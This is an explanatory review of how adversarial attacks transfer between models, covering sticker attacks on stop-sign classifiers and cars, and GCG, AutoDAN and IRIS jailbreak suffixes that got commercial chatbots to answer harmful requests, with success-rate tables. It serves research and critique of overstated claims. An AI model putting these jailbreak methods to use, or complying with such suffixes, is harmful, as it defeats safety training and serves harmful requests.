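In the same month, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car's movement protects it. They tested YOLO, a detector. Detectors find the objects in a whole scene, draw a box around each and name it, whereas classifiers only label the image they receive. A car needs a detector because its camera images aren't already cropped to the sign.

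Lu and colleagues altered photographs of stop signs with three standard attacks, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints. At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by the most effective attack. At 1.5 metres it found 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect. They also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misread the altered prints, though it mistook one for a sports ball in two frames. They reasoned that a car could take a majority vote over successive frames and would usually identify the sign correctly.

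These results support a weaker claim than the title. At 1.5 metres, YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs, which left little room for any attack to reduce detection further. One attack, built on a separate classifier, did more damage from further away. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 47% of the signs altered by this attack and 67% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres, it detected 7% and 30%. That comparison used only 30 signs, but it goes against the idea that distance always helps the car.

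All three attacks were designed for a fixed digital image, so their failure from a moving car was weak evidence about attacks designed to work from a moving car. The paper concluded only that "we might not need to worry about it in many real circumstances". It also asked whether anyone could construct an adversarial example that works under most viewing conditions.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that this was possible. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation, looks for an altered object x′ that does well on average over many views:

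maximise E[ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ], for t drawn at random from T

Here x is the original object, y is the label the attacker wants, and t is a random change of view, such as a rotation or a shift in lighting, drawn from a chosen range T. P is the probability that the classifier assigns to y, and d measures how different the altered object looks from the original. The weight λ sets how much that difference counts. RP2 also averages over views, but it uses real photographs as well as simulated changes.

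Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that a standard ImageNet classifier, Inception-v3, labelled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and as a turtle in 2. It labelled their baseball as an espresso in 59 photographs and as a baseball in 10. These results showed that a change of viewpoint does not defeat every attack.

But they also wrote that they had demonstrated "conclusively that adversarial examples are a practical concern in real-world systems". They had tested two objects on one classifier, to which they had white-box access, and had used no detector or vehicle. In the simulation used to design the objects, the camera's distance varied by only a fifth, while a car that approaches a sign from 40 feet to 5 feet changes its distance eightfold. On distance, the photographs by Eykholt and colleagues were a better answer to Lu than the turtle was.

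In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues published *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They had run two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos that Eykholt and colleagues had made of altered stop signs. Both detectors found every altered sign in the published photographs, and in the videos they found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

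Lu and colleagues attributed the stickers' failure to fool the detectors to cropping. The two classifiers had received images 32 pixels square, which the sign nearly filled, so its apparent size and position hardly changed as the camera moved. A detector places its boxes imprecisely, so the stickers land in a different part of the box each time. It also processes more of the surroundings. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't rule out a simpler one. The stickers had been fitted to two classifiers and were tested on two detectors, so the experiment measured whether the attack transferred to other models, and a pattern fitted to YOLO might still have fooled it.

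This time Lu, Sibai and Fabry claimed only that there was no evidence yet of a physical pattern that could fool a detector, not that detectors were immune. Within two months, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), they fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, in some cases with physical objects, though they needed large alterations.

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt's group agreed that the earlier alterations were "insufficient to extend to object detectors". They then made new posters and stickers that caused a detector to miss a real stop sign, and others that made it detect one where there was none. *ShapeShifter* (2018) described stop signs that fooled Faster R-CNN with changes large enough that a person would probably notice them. Anyone who cited the October paper in late 2018 as proof that detectors were safe was repeating a claim its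 own authors had overturned.

### Tests on production cars

An attack that fools a detector in a laboratory may not fool a real car. Manufacturers don't publish their sign-recognition models, so an attacker usually has to develop the attack on another model and rely on it transferring to the car's. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first physical attack to succeed against a commercial car's sign recognition. The researchers altered speed limit signs and consistently fooled the system under real driving conditions, without access to its internals. This showed that such an attack was possible, but not how many cars it would work on.

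*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested three published hiding attacks, which aim to make the system miss a sign, on four commercial cars. Two of the 30 combinations tested succeeded, a rate of 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. One of the three attacks was the 2018 version of RP2, designed for detectors, but the test did not include the famous black and white stickers.

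The researchers suggest that a design feature they call spatial memorisation may be a major reason for the low rate. A system with this feature remembers a sign after recognising it, even if later frames no longer show it. A hiding attack then has to work in every frame from the moment the sign comes into range, because one correct reading defeats it. An attack that succeeds in 85% of frames, as in the drive-by test on LISA-CNN, could still fail against such a car.

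The argument is sound, but it doesn't explain which cars resisted the attacks. Both successes were on a car with the memory, and a car without it resisted every attack. The attacks may also have transferred poorly from the models they were built on, which could account for much of the result, and two successes are too few to tell the explanations apart. The test does show that the success rates in the original papers are a poor guide to how the attacks perform on a production car.

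Memory should help an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, since one mistaken detection may be enough. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested such an attack on cars from two leading brands. They used an image generator to make pictures that resemble a logo or street art but that a detector classifies as a road sign. They tested one car with a fake 5 km/h speed limit sign, because it couldn't recognise any stop signs, and the other with a fake children-crossing sign. They drove past ten times in each scenario and cleared the system's memory between runs. The false sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs.

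This is strong evidence that attacks can transfer to commercial products, and it rules out any general claim that production cars resist physical attacks. How well an attack transfers depends heavily on the method. In simulation, an older attack that Ma and colleagues used for comparison succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector it was built for and between 0.5% and 20.4% of the time on seven others. The new attack averaged 82.7% across all eight detectors.

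Even so, success on the two cars meant that an icon appeared on a screen. Ma and colleagues report emergency stops in ten out of ten runs, but those runs took place in a driving simulator. The pictures did not blend in especially well either. Of 121 people, 21% thought they showed a real sign, and only 41% thought they were likely to appear in daily life.

Whether a misread sign leads to an accident depends on the rest of the car. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that a vandal can cover a stop sign with a bag or knock it down far more easily than they can compute stickers. Wind also blows signs over, and some junctions lack signs they should have. A self-driving car has to cope with missing stop signs anyway, and one that can do so should also cope with a sign it fails to recognize because of stickers. The argument applies less well to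 false signs, which can make a car brake hard in fast traffic.

### Tests in 2026

Most tests published in 2026 again used laboratory models or simulators. For *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers stuck two printed RP2 bars on a real 35 mph speed limit sign, covering about 19% of it. They photographed the sign from four distances and gave each picture to four ordinary classifiers, which read it correctly in 6 of 16 cases. With the researchers' defence, the same four designs read it correctly in 12. The bars had been built on other models, so RP2 can transfer between classifiers. But the farthest photograph was taken from 4.58 metres, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in a third of a second.

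In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), simulated pedestrians carried patches that made a simulated car detect stop signs and halt. The patches also worked on a detector and in a simulated town that hadn't been used to build them. The researchers counted a stop only when the car's software reported a stop sign, to rule out stops caused by the pedestrians themselves.

A newer kind of attack uses words instead of stickers. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026), an article in the car magazine *The Drive*, describes experiments in which a printed sign reading "Proceed" caused a driving model that can read text to drive through an occupied pedestrian crossing. Such signs succeeded in 81.8% of simulated driving tests, and one also worked on a miniature robotic car in a hallway. A source at a self-driving company told the magazine that no production car relies solely on this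 type of model.

### From two classifiers to "self-driving cars"

Early press coverage overstated the experiment. A headline in *The Drive* reads "Researchers Fool Self-Driving Cars With Stickers on Street Signs", but the researchers had fooled two classifiers, and the only car they used carried a smartphone.

Ismail's article of 26 February 2026 is more careful, but blurs the same distinction. Ismail gives an altered stop sign and misleading lane markings as two examples of researchers fooling "self-driving systems". For the stop sign, Ismail links to an Ars Technica article of September 2017 about stickers that could confuse self-driving cars. The lane-marking example involved a Tesla running Autopilot. Ismail then says that such attacks have little effect in the real world, because a car that misses a stop sign will still sense cross traffic and brake. That is a fair point about the design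 of self-driving cars, but a reader would not learn from it that the sticker experiment never included a self-driving car.

Researchers have sometimes mentioned the limits of these attacks alongside their successes. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) says that stickers made a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and in the next sentence that Lu and colleagues found the same attack did not affect detectors.

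The strong version was still circulating without qualification on 22 July 2026. In *停车路牌贴胶带，AI误认限速标志加速冲过*, a video caption on the Chinese portal Sina, 十八子金名 (2026) told viewers that a few strips of tape on a stop sign will make the AI mistake it for a speed limit sign and accelerate through. The 2017 experiment produced that misreading but not the acceleration, because its classifiers did not control a vehicle.

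## Did the 2023 suffix attack work on every chatbot?

No. In the 2023 paper that introduced the attack, suffixes got about 87% of harmful requests past GPT-3.5 but only 2% past Claude 2, counting a request as a success if any of up to four suffixes worked. Later tests found almost no transfer to several open models with thorough safety training. The paper reporting this correction was mostly right, but its first title was too strong, and it understated how well the attack can work on a model whose internals the attacker can see. By 2025, a newer method had produced strings that worked on most requests to several commercial models.

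### Triggers before chatbots

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, brought universal perturbations from images to text. They searched for short strings that push a model towards a chosen output whatever text they are attached to. The search swaps one token for another, using the gradient to estimate which swap would help most on average over a batch of texts. As they write in the abstract, the triggers "transfer to other models for all tasks we consider", but how well they transferred varied a great deal.

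In one task, models judged whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Adding a single word cut accuracy on the "follows" pairs from about 89% to below 1% on the two models used to find the word, and from 90.9% to 0.5% on a third model not used in the search. However, all three had learned from the same data, in which that word was the one most strongly associated with contradiction. Any other model that had learned to rely on this association would probably have failed too.

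In another task, models answered questions about a paragraph, and an attack succeeded only if the model gave exactly the answer the attacker had chosen. The triggers worked on 32–48% of questions for the source model and 4–50% for three other models. Wallace and colleagues then rebuilt the triggers using two copies of the source model that differed only in their random seed. For "who", "when" and "where" questions, transfer to the other models improved in seven of nine cases. The abstract reports a success rate of 72% on "why" questions. This figure appears to come from a shortened trigger tested on one of the other models, which the researchers had queried to choose which words to drop. The original trigger worked on 31.6% of "why" questions for the source model.

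The result closest to later work on chatbots involved GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with no safety training. A trigger built on the version with 117 million parameters led to explicitly racist text in 63% of samples from that version and 58% of samples from the version with 345 million parameters. The attack transferred almost completely, but between two sizes of the same model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they had attacked only models trained on the same dataset, and left triggers that work across datasets to future research.

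### What the search optimises

Chatbots trained to refuse were harder to attack, and according to Zou and colleagues, earlier automatic searches had mostly failed on them. One difficulty was that a harmful answer can take many forms, so a search has no single text to aim for. Zou and colleagues targeted only the opening of the reply, an affirmative line that repeats the request, because a model that has started to comply usually continues. Repeating the request matters because a suffix that in effect told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also get a "sure".

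Let s be the suffix, Pᵢ a harmful request, yᵢ the affirmative opening for that request, and pₘ(y | x) the probability that model m begins its reply to x with y. GCG then looks for the suffix that does the following:

minimise Σₘ Σᵢ −log pₘ( yᵢ | Pᵢ + s )

The inner sum runs over 25 requests and the outer sum over the source models. Each term gets smaller as a model becomes more likely to start complying with a request. At each step, the search uses the gradient to find promising token swaps, computes the exact total for a sample of them, and keeps the swap with the lowest total.

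Zou and colleagues hoped the two sums would produce a suffix that was both universal and transferable. A suffix that exploits the wording of one request improves one term and does little for the other 24, so the search favours suffixes that work regardless of the request. The outer sum likewise favours suffixes that work across models, much as the method of Liu and colleagues did for images.

But the source models had a lot in common. Their gradients are easy to add up only if the models split text into the same tokens. Zou and colleagues used two sizes of Vicuna and two of Guanaco, open chatbots that academic researchers had made by further training Meta's LLaMA. A suffix that works on all four may depend on something peculiar to LLaMA.

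### Success rates on five commercial models

Zou and colleagues built two suffixes on the Vicuna models and a third on all four source models, then tested them on 388 new requests. The table gives the share of requests each model complied with.

| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A plain instruction to start with an affirmative phrase | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
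| The better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| The suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Each of these four strings in turn, until one works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The highest rates are all in the last row, where the attacker gets up to four attempts at each request. No single string reached the 80% needed at δ = 0.2 on any of the five models, though the joined suffixes came very close on GPT-3.5. On GPT-4, the best single string reached 34.5%, which is 26.5 percentage points above the 8.0% compliance rate without a suffix. Joining the suffixes made the attack less effective on GPT-4, which often responded to the long string with a request for clarification.

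The results on GPT-3.5 were still striking: a string built on small open models, without access to GPT-3.5, raised its compliance from 1.8% to 47.4%. But Claude 2 complied with only about eight of 388 requests, even counting all four attempts.

The paper gives several figures for GPT-4. The overview of the results reports 53.6%, apparently for suffixes built on Vicuna alone, and the introduction reports "up to 84%" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together. The table reports 46.9% with four attempts allowed. That is the safest figure to quote, along with the number of attempts, because the table is the most detailed account.

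The columns aren't fully comparable either. Zou and colleagues turned off random word choice for the OpenAI and Anthropic models and took one reply to each prompt. For Google's PaLM 2, they left it on, collected eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. The 66.0% is therefore based on up to 32 replies per request.

The paper opens with an illustration of harmful replies from ChatGPT, Claude 2, Bard and Llama 2. Its caption says that a single prompt "consistently circumvents the alignment" of commercial models including these, which doesn't fit the 2.1% success rate on Claude 2. The Claude 2 reply also needed manual help. The researchers explain later in the paper that, before using the suffix, they drew the chatbot into a word game that replaced key terms in the request. On GPT-3.5, one researcher got nearly all of the failed requests through by spending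 up to 30 seconds rewording each one. People who read only the percentages could easily miss how much of this was ordinary human jailbreaking.

Zou and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that the GPT-3.5 result would generalise. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies, and attacks on images were already known to transfer unusually well from a copied model to the original. They proposed making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether the attack's success rates rose. They also suspected that a filter in Claude's chat interface had blocked some prompts. The abstract includes both the caveat about Vicuna and the phrase "highly transferable".

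The attack looked stronger in the paper's tests on open models, with success close to 100% on several that weren't used in the search for suffixes. But some of these models weren't hard to attack. Simply telling Pythia-12B to start with an affirmative phrase worked just as well as the suffixes. The suffixes worked much less often on ChatGLM-6B.

### A negative result in an appendix

In October 2023, Zhang, Guo and colleagues proposed their own attack in *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* and ran GCG for comparison. They built one suffix using the same four source models and 25 requests, tried it on the 520 requests in AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' collection, and scored the replies in two ways.

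| Model | Replies that another model judged harmful | Replies without a refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (a source model) | 76.9% | 73.5% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 21.0% | 62.5% |
| Marcoroni-7B | 49.6% | 95.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-LoRA-assemble | 40.6% | 94.8% |

In an appendix, they concluded that GCG is "NOT strongly transferrable across LLMs". The first column supports this, but the second doesn't, because the attack had a higher success rate on two of the three new models than on the source model. One of their examples helps explain the difference. A model was asked for a hacking script, but the suffix happened to contain words that resembled a request for a programming tutorial, so the model wrote a harmless teaching script instead. That reply counts as a success in the second column because it contains no refusal.

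This was a side result, and the evidence is thin. Zhang and colleagues used a single suffix and did not subtract the rate for requests without it. Their judge, Marcoroni-7B, was also one of the targets. They also had an interest in showing that a rival attack was weak. The result would still have mattered to anyone choosing between the two attacks, because by the first measure, a plain instruction to begin with an affirmative phrase beat the suffix on three of the four models, including Vicuna-7B.

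### Thirteen open models

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) mainly studied whether suffixes transfer from the models they were built on to other models. They built three suffixes on each of three groups of models taken from Zou and colleagues (Vicuna-7B alone, both Vicunas, and both Vicunas with both Guanacos) and tried them on 13 open models. They used Llama Guard, a model trained to label harmful text, to judge the responses, and reported ΔASR, the increase in attack success rate over the rate without a suffix. They tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests used to build them, which should have favoured the attack.

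Six of the 13 models were preference-optimised for safety: two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, two of Google's Gemma, and two versions of Starling. The average change in attack success rate (ΔASR) was close to zero on all six, whichever source models were used. Among the other seven, some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat, Koala-7B and Guanaco-7B, but OpenChat-3.5 resisted them even though it wasn't preference-optimised for safety.

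Meade and colleagues then built suffixes on the preference-optimised models themselves, one at a time and in pairs, but this didn't help. Suffixes built on the smaller Llama 2 failed on the larger one, and vice versa.

The journal version of August 2025 adds two other attack methods, BEAST and AutoDAN, with similar results. The BEAST result is weak evidence because Meade and colleagues got the attack to work on only 33% of requests on Vicuna-7B, the model they built it on, which left little to transfer to other models. BEAST's inventors had reported 95% on Vicuna-7B. For AutoDAN, even the inventors had reported only 6% when moving from Vicuna-7B to Llama 2.

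#### Why they blame the choice of models

Their experiment differed from the original in its requests, judge and range of models, and any of these could have caused the low rates. To find out which, Meade and colleagues repeated part of the original experiment as closely as they could. They used 25 random requests from AdvBench, all four source models and 500 search steps. They then tried 388 new requests, scored the replies by looking for refusal phrases, and reported the best of three suffixes.

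Meade and colleagues got rates similar to the original ones on four models that both studies had tested, but the same suffixes did nothing on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The abstract of the 2023 paper lists Llama 2 among the models on which the attack worked, but Meade and colleagues point out that the paper gives no transfer rate for it. From these results, they concluded that the two studies disagree because theirs tested a wider range of models.

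The argument is reasonable, but the reproduction is a weaker test of transfer than it seems. Of the four models on which the results matched the original, three (Guanaco-7B and the two Vicunas) had been used to build the suffixes, and only MPT-7B-Chat was new. A separate test also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, so the original result held up on two new models.

Searching too long may also explain some of the low success rates on the 13 models. In their main experiment, Meade and colleagues let each search run for up to 24 hours, or about 1,730 steps on average, and kept the suffix that fitted the source models best. Zou and colleagues had stopped at 500 steps and found that even this could be too many. In one of their runs, success on commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, probably because the suffix was fitting the source models too closely. A long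 search can't explain the failure on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where 500 steps didn't work either.

Meade and colleagues also found little transfer to GPT-4 but drew no conclusion from it, because OpenAI may have added patches or filters that blocked the suffixes. Their success on GPT-3.5 is easier to interpret, since it's hard to see how a hidden filter could make a useless suffix work. GPT-3.5 had been trained on human preferences too, so such training alone isn't enough to stop transfer.

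#### Refusals without the resistance

Another of their experiments shows why a model that refuses well may still be easy to attack. They took the Llama 2 base model, which has no safety training, and trained it on answers from the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat. The copy learned to refuse almost perfectly, giving harmful replies to an average of 0.2% of requests across five sets of harmful requests, compared with 0.0% for the original.

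They then ran GCG on both. After 100 steps, the suffixes had raised the attack's success rate on the copy by at least 40 percentage points but still had no effect on the original. The copy had learned when to refuse by imitating the original's answers, but it had gained little of the original's resistance to attack.

One of the researchers' own experiments counts against the idea that preference training provides the resistance. They trained a small model, with 1.3 billion parameters, on the same data in two ways, once with DPO and once on example answers alone. GCG broke both versions equally fast. The researchers suspect that the model was too small or the data too limited for DPO to work properly. Several of the six resistant models had also been tested extensively by people trying to break them, which could explain part of the difference.

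### From "not universal" to "not consistently transferable"

The journal version has a new title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, and more careful wording. According to the 2024 abstract, people believed the triggers to be "universally transferable", but the experiments showed that they "are not universal". In the 2025 abstract, these phrases became "highly transferable" and "not consistently transferable".

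The new title is better because the first was misleading. It used "universal" to mean that a suffix works on every model. The word more often means that one suffix works on most requests to a given model. The paper supports universality in this sense, though someone who read only the first title would have concluded the opposite. Suffixes built on models trained only on example answers also worked on requests they had not been fitted to, including requests for hate speech and questions on controversial topics. For the four such models that Meade and colleagues discuss in most detail, the suffixes helped even more on 25 new AdvBench requests than on the original 25.

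The old title also disputed a claim that Zou and colleagues had not quite made. They had reported that their suffixes almost always failed on Claude 2, so they could hardly have believed that the suffixes worked on every model. They did claim that transfer was strong and "pervasive across the models we studied", which the new wording directly contradicts.

Meade and colleagues call transfer inconsistent when a suffix built on one group of source models doesn't work on a majority of the others. They say they aren't claiming that no suffix can transfer to preference-optimised models, only that GCG doesn't find such suffixes reliably. The later version is harsher on one point, calling the transfer "poor and inconsistent" where the earlier abstract had only "inconsistent".

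### Are preference-optimised models hard to attack directly?

Both versions also say that preference-optimised models are "extremely hard to jailbreak" even when the attacker builds the suffix on the model itself. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, three such suffixes raised the success rate by an average of only 4 percentage points. But Zou and colleagues had built a single suffix on Llama-2-7B-Chat that worked on 88% of the 25 requests used to build it and 84% of 100 new ones.

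Some of the gap may come from differences in model size and scoring. Meade and colleagues also ran Llama 2 with a long system prompt telling it to be safe and avoid harmful content, which can make jailbreaks much harder. GCG also gives very different results from one run to the next, which may explain part of the gap.

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, built 50 GCG suffixes on Llama 2, each for a different request. Only 34% of them worked on the request they were built for. But when they tried every suffix on all 50 requests, the best one worked on 88%. They also repeated the search for individual requests with ten random seeds, and the resulting suffixes varied widely in strength.

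So the two earlier results are compatible. Meade and colleagues averaged over three runs, and two of their three suffixes built jointly on both sizes of Llama 2 got no harmful reply from either. Zou and colleagues reported one suffix, which worked well. The 88% that Huang and colleagues found is somewhat inflated, since they chose the best suffix using the same 50 requests they scored it on. The 84% doesn't have this problem because it comes from new requests.

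The average run is the right figure for comparing the safety training of two models. An attacker, however, needs only one good suffix and can discard the others, and on an open-weight model nobody sees the failed attempts. Meade and colleagues argue that they used more computing power than an average attacker has. That may be true, but an attacker can also copy a suffix that somebody else has found. The phrase "extremely hard to jailbreak" therefore fairly describes how these models hold up against a typical GCG run, but it overstates their security.

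Surprisingly, the best general-purpose suffix did far better than suffixes made for individual requests, even though it should be easier to find a suffix for one request than for 50. Huang and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody had documented this before, though there were signs of it in the 2023 results. On Llama 2, suffixes that Zou and colleagues built for individual requests worked 56% of the time, compared with 88% for the one suffix they built for 25 requests at once. GCG probably stops well short of the best available suffix in many searches, so a failed search is poor evidence that a model is safe.

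### How far the best suffixes travel

Huang and colleagues also measured how well suffixes transfer between models. They built 50 GCG suffixes on each of five open models and, for each pair of source and target models, reported the suffix that worked on the most requests. The table shows how these best suffixes did on each target, from the least effective source model to the most effective.

| Target model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
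|---|---|---|
| Vicuna v1.5 | 80% | 100% |
| Mistral v0.2 | 56% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 92% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 26% | 80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 2% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 2% |

The test favors the attacker, who would have to try all 50 suffixes on the target to know which was best. GCG still rarely worked on the two Llama models, GPT-4 or GPT-4o. This supports Meade and colleagues' finding on Llama 2, though the two studies used different suffixes and selection rules. Success also depended far more on the target model than on the model used to build the suffixes. Suffixes built on Llama 2 worked on 80% of requests to Vicuna, but those built on Vicuna worked on only 2% of requests to Llama 2.

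On GPT-3.5, the best suffix built on Vicuna reached a 54% success rate, while one built on Mistral v0.1 reached 92%. This complicates the explanation Zou and colleagues had offered, that Vicuna's suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's replies. Vicuna's training may have helped in 2023, but GPT-3.5 was evidently vulnerable to suffixes from other models too.

The attack's measured success rate on GPT-4 fell from 34.5% with a single suffix in 2023 to at most 2% in 2025. The 2023 figure could still be accurate, because Zou and colleagues had warned OpenAI before publishing, the 2025 test may have used a later version of GPT-4, and the two teams used different suffixes, requests and judges.

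### A stronger method, and the 76% on GPT-4o

Huang and colleagues mainly wanted to introduce a better attack, IRIS. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues had found a pattern of activity inside language models that largely determines whether they refuse. IRIS searches for a suffix that both suppresses this pattern and makes a compliant reply more likely. It provides a new goal for an existing search method, such as GCG or AutoDAN, and isn't a complete attack on its own.

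According to its abstract, IRIS reached a 76% success rate on GPT-4o, which seems to overturn the finding that suffixes transfer poorly. The researchers built every suffix on Llama 3, chose one using 50 requests and tested it on 50 others. The next table separates the contributions to this result.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
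| IRIS with GCG | 86% | 30% | 22% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 60% | 56% |
| IRIS with AutoDAN | 90% | 52% | 86% | 76% |

AutoDAN starts from a jailbreak written by a person and improves it through repeated small changes. On GPT-4o, it reached 56% alone and 76% with IRIS. IRIS also added 20 percentage points to GCG, and that fully automatic combination reached 22%. Most of the 76% therefore comes from a method with a handwritten starting point. Huang and colleagues list as a limitation that the AutoDAN version is only partly automatic, but the abstract doesn't mention this.

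The 76%, or 38 of 50 requests, also depends on the choice of requests and judge. On HarmBench, a separate collection of 200 requests, the same attack reached 56% on GPT-4o with the benchmark's own judge and 44% with Llama Guard 2. Huang and colleagues think automatic judges undercount the attack's successes, partly because they miss harmful replies in foreign languages. If so, the true rates are higher, but the choice of requests would still make a large difference.

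The result is still important because it shows that safety training on preferences does not give a model general protection against transferred attacks. One fixed string, built on a small open model, got harmful answers from GPT-4o to about half of the requests on an unfamiliar benchmark. The attack's success rate was 54% on o1-mini and 66% on o3-mini, OpenAI models that reason at length before they answer, and 90% on DeepSeek's reasoning model.

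Llama 2 remained difficult but possible to attack. Suffixes from the main version of IRIS with GCG, built on Llama 3, transferred to it 8% of the time. A variant that acts on a different representation of the model's internal activity reached 32%.

Meade and colleagues were careful not to claim that transferable suffixes don't exist, so IRIS doesn't contradict them. Huang and colleagues, however, wrongly write that the earlier work disproved the claim that GCG "cannot transfer to a broad range of target models". It had challenged the claim that GCG can transfer that broadly.

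The newest models in these tests date from early 2025, so none of the rates should be applied to chatbots from late 2026.

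## Why do some attacks carry over to other models and others not?

An attack carries over when the target model responds to the altered input much like the model the attack was developed on. Image classifiers trained on similar photographs often respond alike because they learn to rely on many of the same subtle patterns. Image jailbreaks against vision-language models mostly fail on other models, probably because each model represents images internally in its own way. Researchers developed most of these explanations after seeing the results, and the explanations still fit past cases better than they predict new ones.

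### What image classifiers have in common

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that a classifier uses any pattern that helps it predict the label, including patterns people can't see. They define a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number. With two possible labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

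E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

A useful feature is robust if it still agrees on average after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature helps a model classify photographs, but a small alteration to a photograph can flip it. If two models have learned the same non-robust feature from their training photographs, an alteration that flips it will mislead both.

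To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 photograph slightly so that a standard model gave it a wrong label, then recorded that label as the correct one. To a person, the altered images just look mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats, for example. The researchers trained a new model on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels. It was right 63.3% of the time when they had picked the wrong labels at random, and 43.7% when each class had one fixed wrong label. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. The 43.7% is stronger evidence because the visible content of those training images always suggested the wrong answer, so the model must have learned from the alterations.

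Ilyas and colleagues then trained five network designs on a mislabelled dataset made with ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from it were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial images fooled most often. That fits the theory, though a correlation across five designs is weak evidence. The paper's title is also broader than its claim. In a footnote, Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, and they cite some that Nakkiran had constructed to avoid exploiting non-robust features. Those examples didn't transfer. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that non-robust features may rest on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, which would make the two less separate than the original experiment suggests.

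*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) counted how many mutually perpendicular directions of change to a handwritten digit would fool a model. On average, about 44 directions fooled one small network, and about 25 of those also fooled a deeper network. The overlap between two convolutional networks was much smaller: about 15 directions fooled one, and about 2 of those also fooled the other.

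They also measured how far a digit has to move to reach a model's boundary, the point where its answer changes. In the direction of the attack, the source model's boundary was 1.64 units away on average, and the target's was only 0.32 units from the source's. The attack moved each digit up to 5 units, far enough to cross both boundaries. This is one reason larger alterations transfer better, as they did when Szegedy and colleagues enlarged theirs.

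Attacks don't always transfer, however, and two accurate models can both be vulnerable without sharing a weakness. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of adversarial images transferred between them. They then changed two central pixels in every image so that the product of their values revealed the digit. Only the quadratic model could use this product. After retraining, both models were still easy to fool, but adversarial images made for one didn't fool the other.

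Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned the intuition into a formula. Let g be the gradient of the target model's error with respect to the input, and ĝ the same gradient for the source model. An attacker who can move the input by a distance ε, but sees only the source model, moves it along ĝ. For small changes, the target's error then rises by about

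ε · ‖g‖ · cos(angle between ĝ and g).

If the source and target are the same model, the cosine is 1. The cosine is also the same in both directions, so when an attack transfers better from model A to model B than from B to A, the difference in this approximation comes from ‖g‖, which depends only on the target. A target with large gradients is easy to fool with attacks made on many different source models.

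Demontis and colleagues confirmed the pattern on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. They also found that simpler source models tend to work better, because their errors change less when the training data change. Mao and colleagues found no such rule on commercial services. The two results don't quite conflict, since Demontis and colleagues had warned that complexity can be compared only between models trained with the same algorithm.

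### A prediction that failed

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how well image jailbreaks transfer between vision-language models (VLMs) and found very little transfer. By 2024, there were good reasons to expect more. Adversarial images transferred between classifiers, the suffixes of Zou and colleagues had worked on several commercial chatbots, and researchers with white-box access could already jailbreak VLMs with images.

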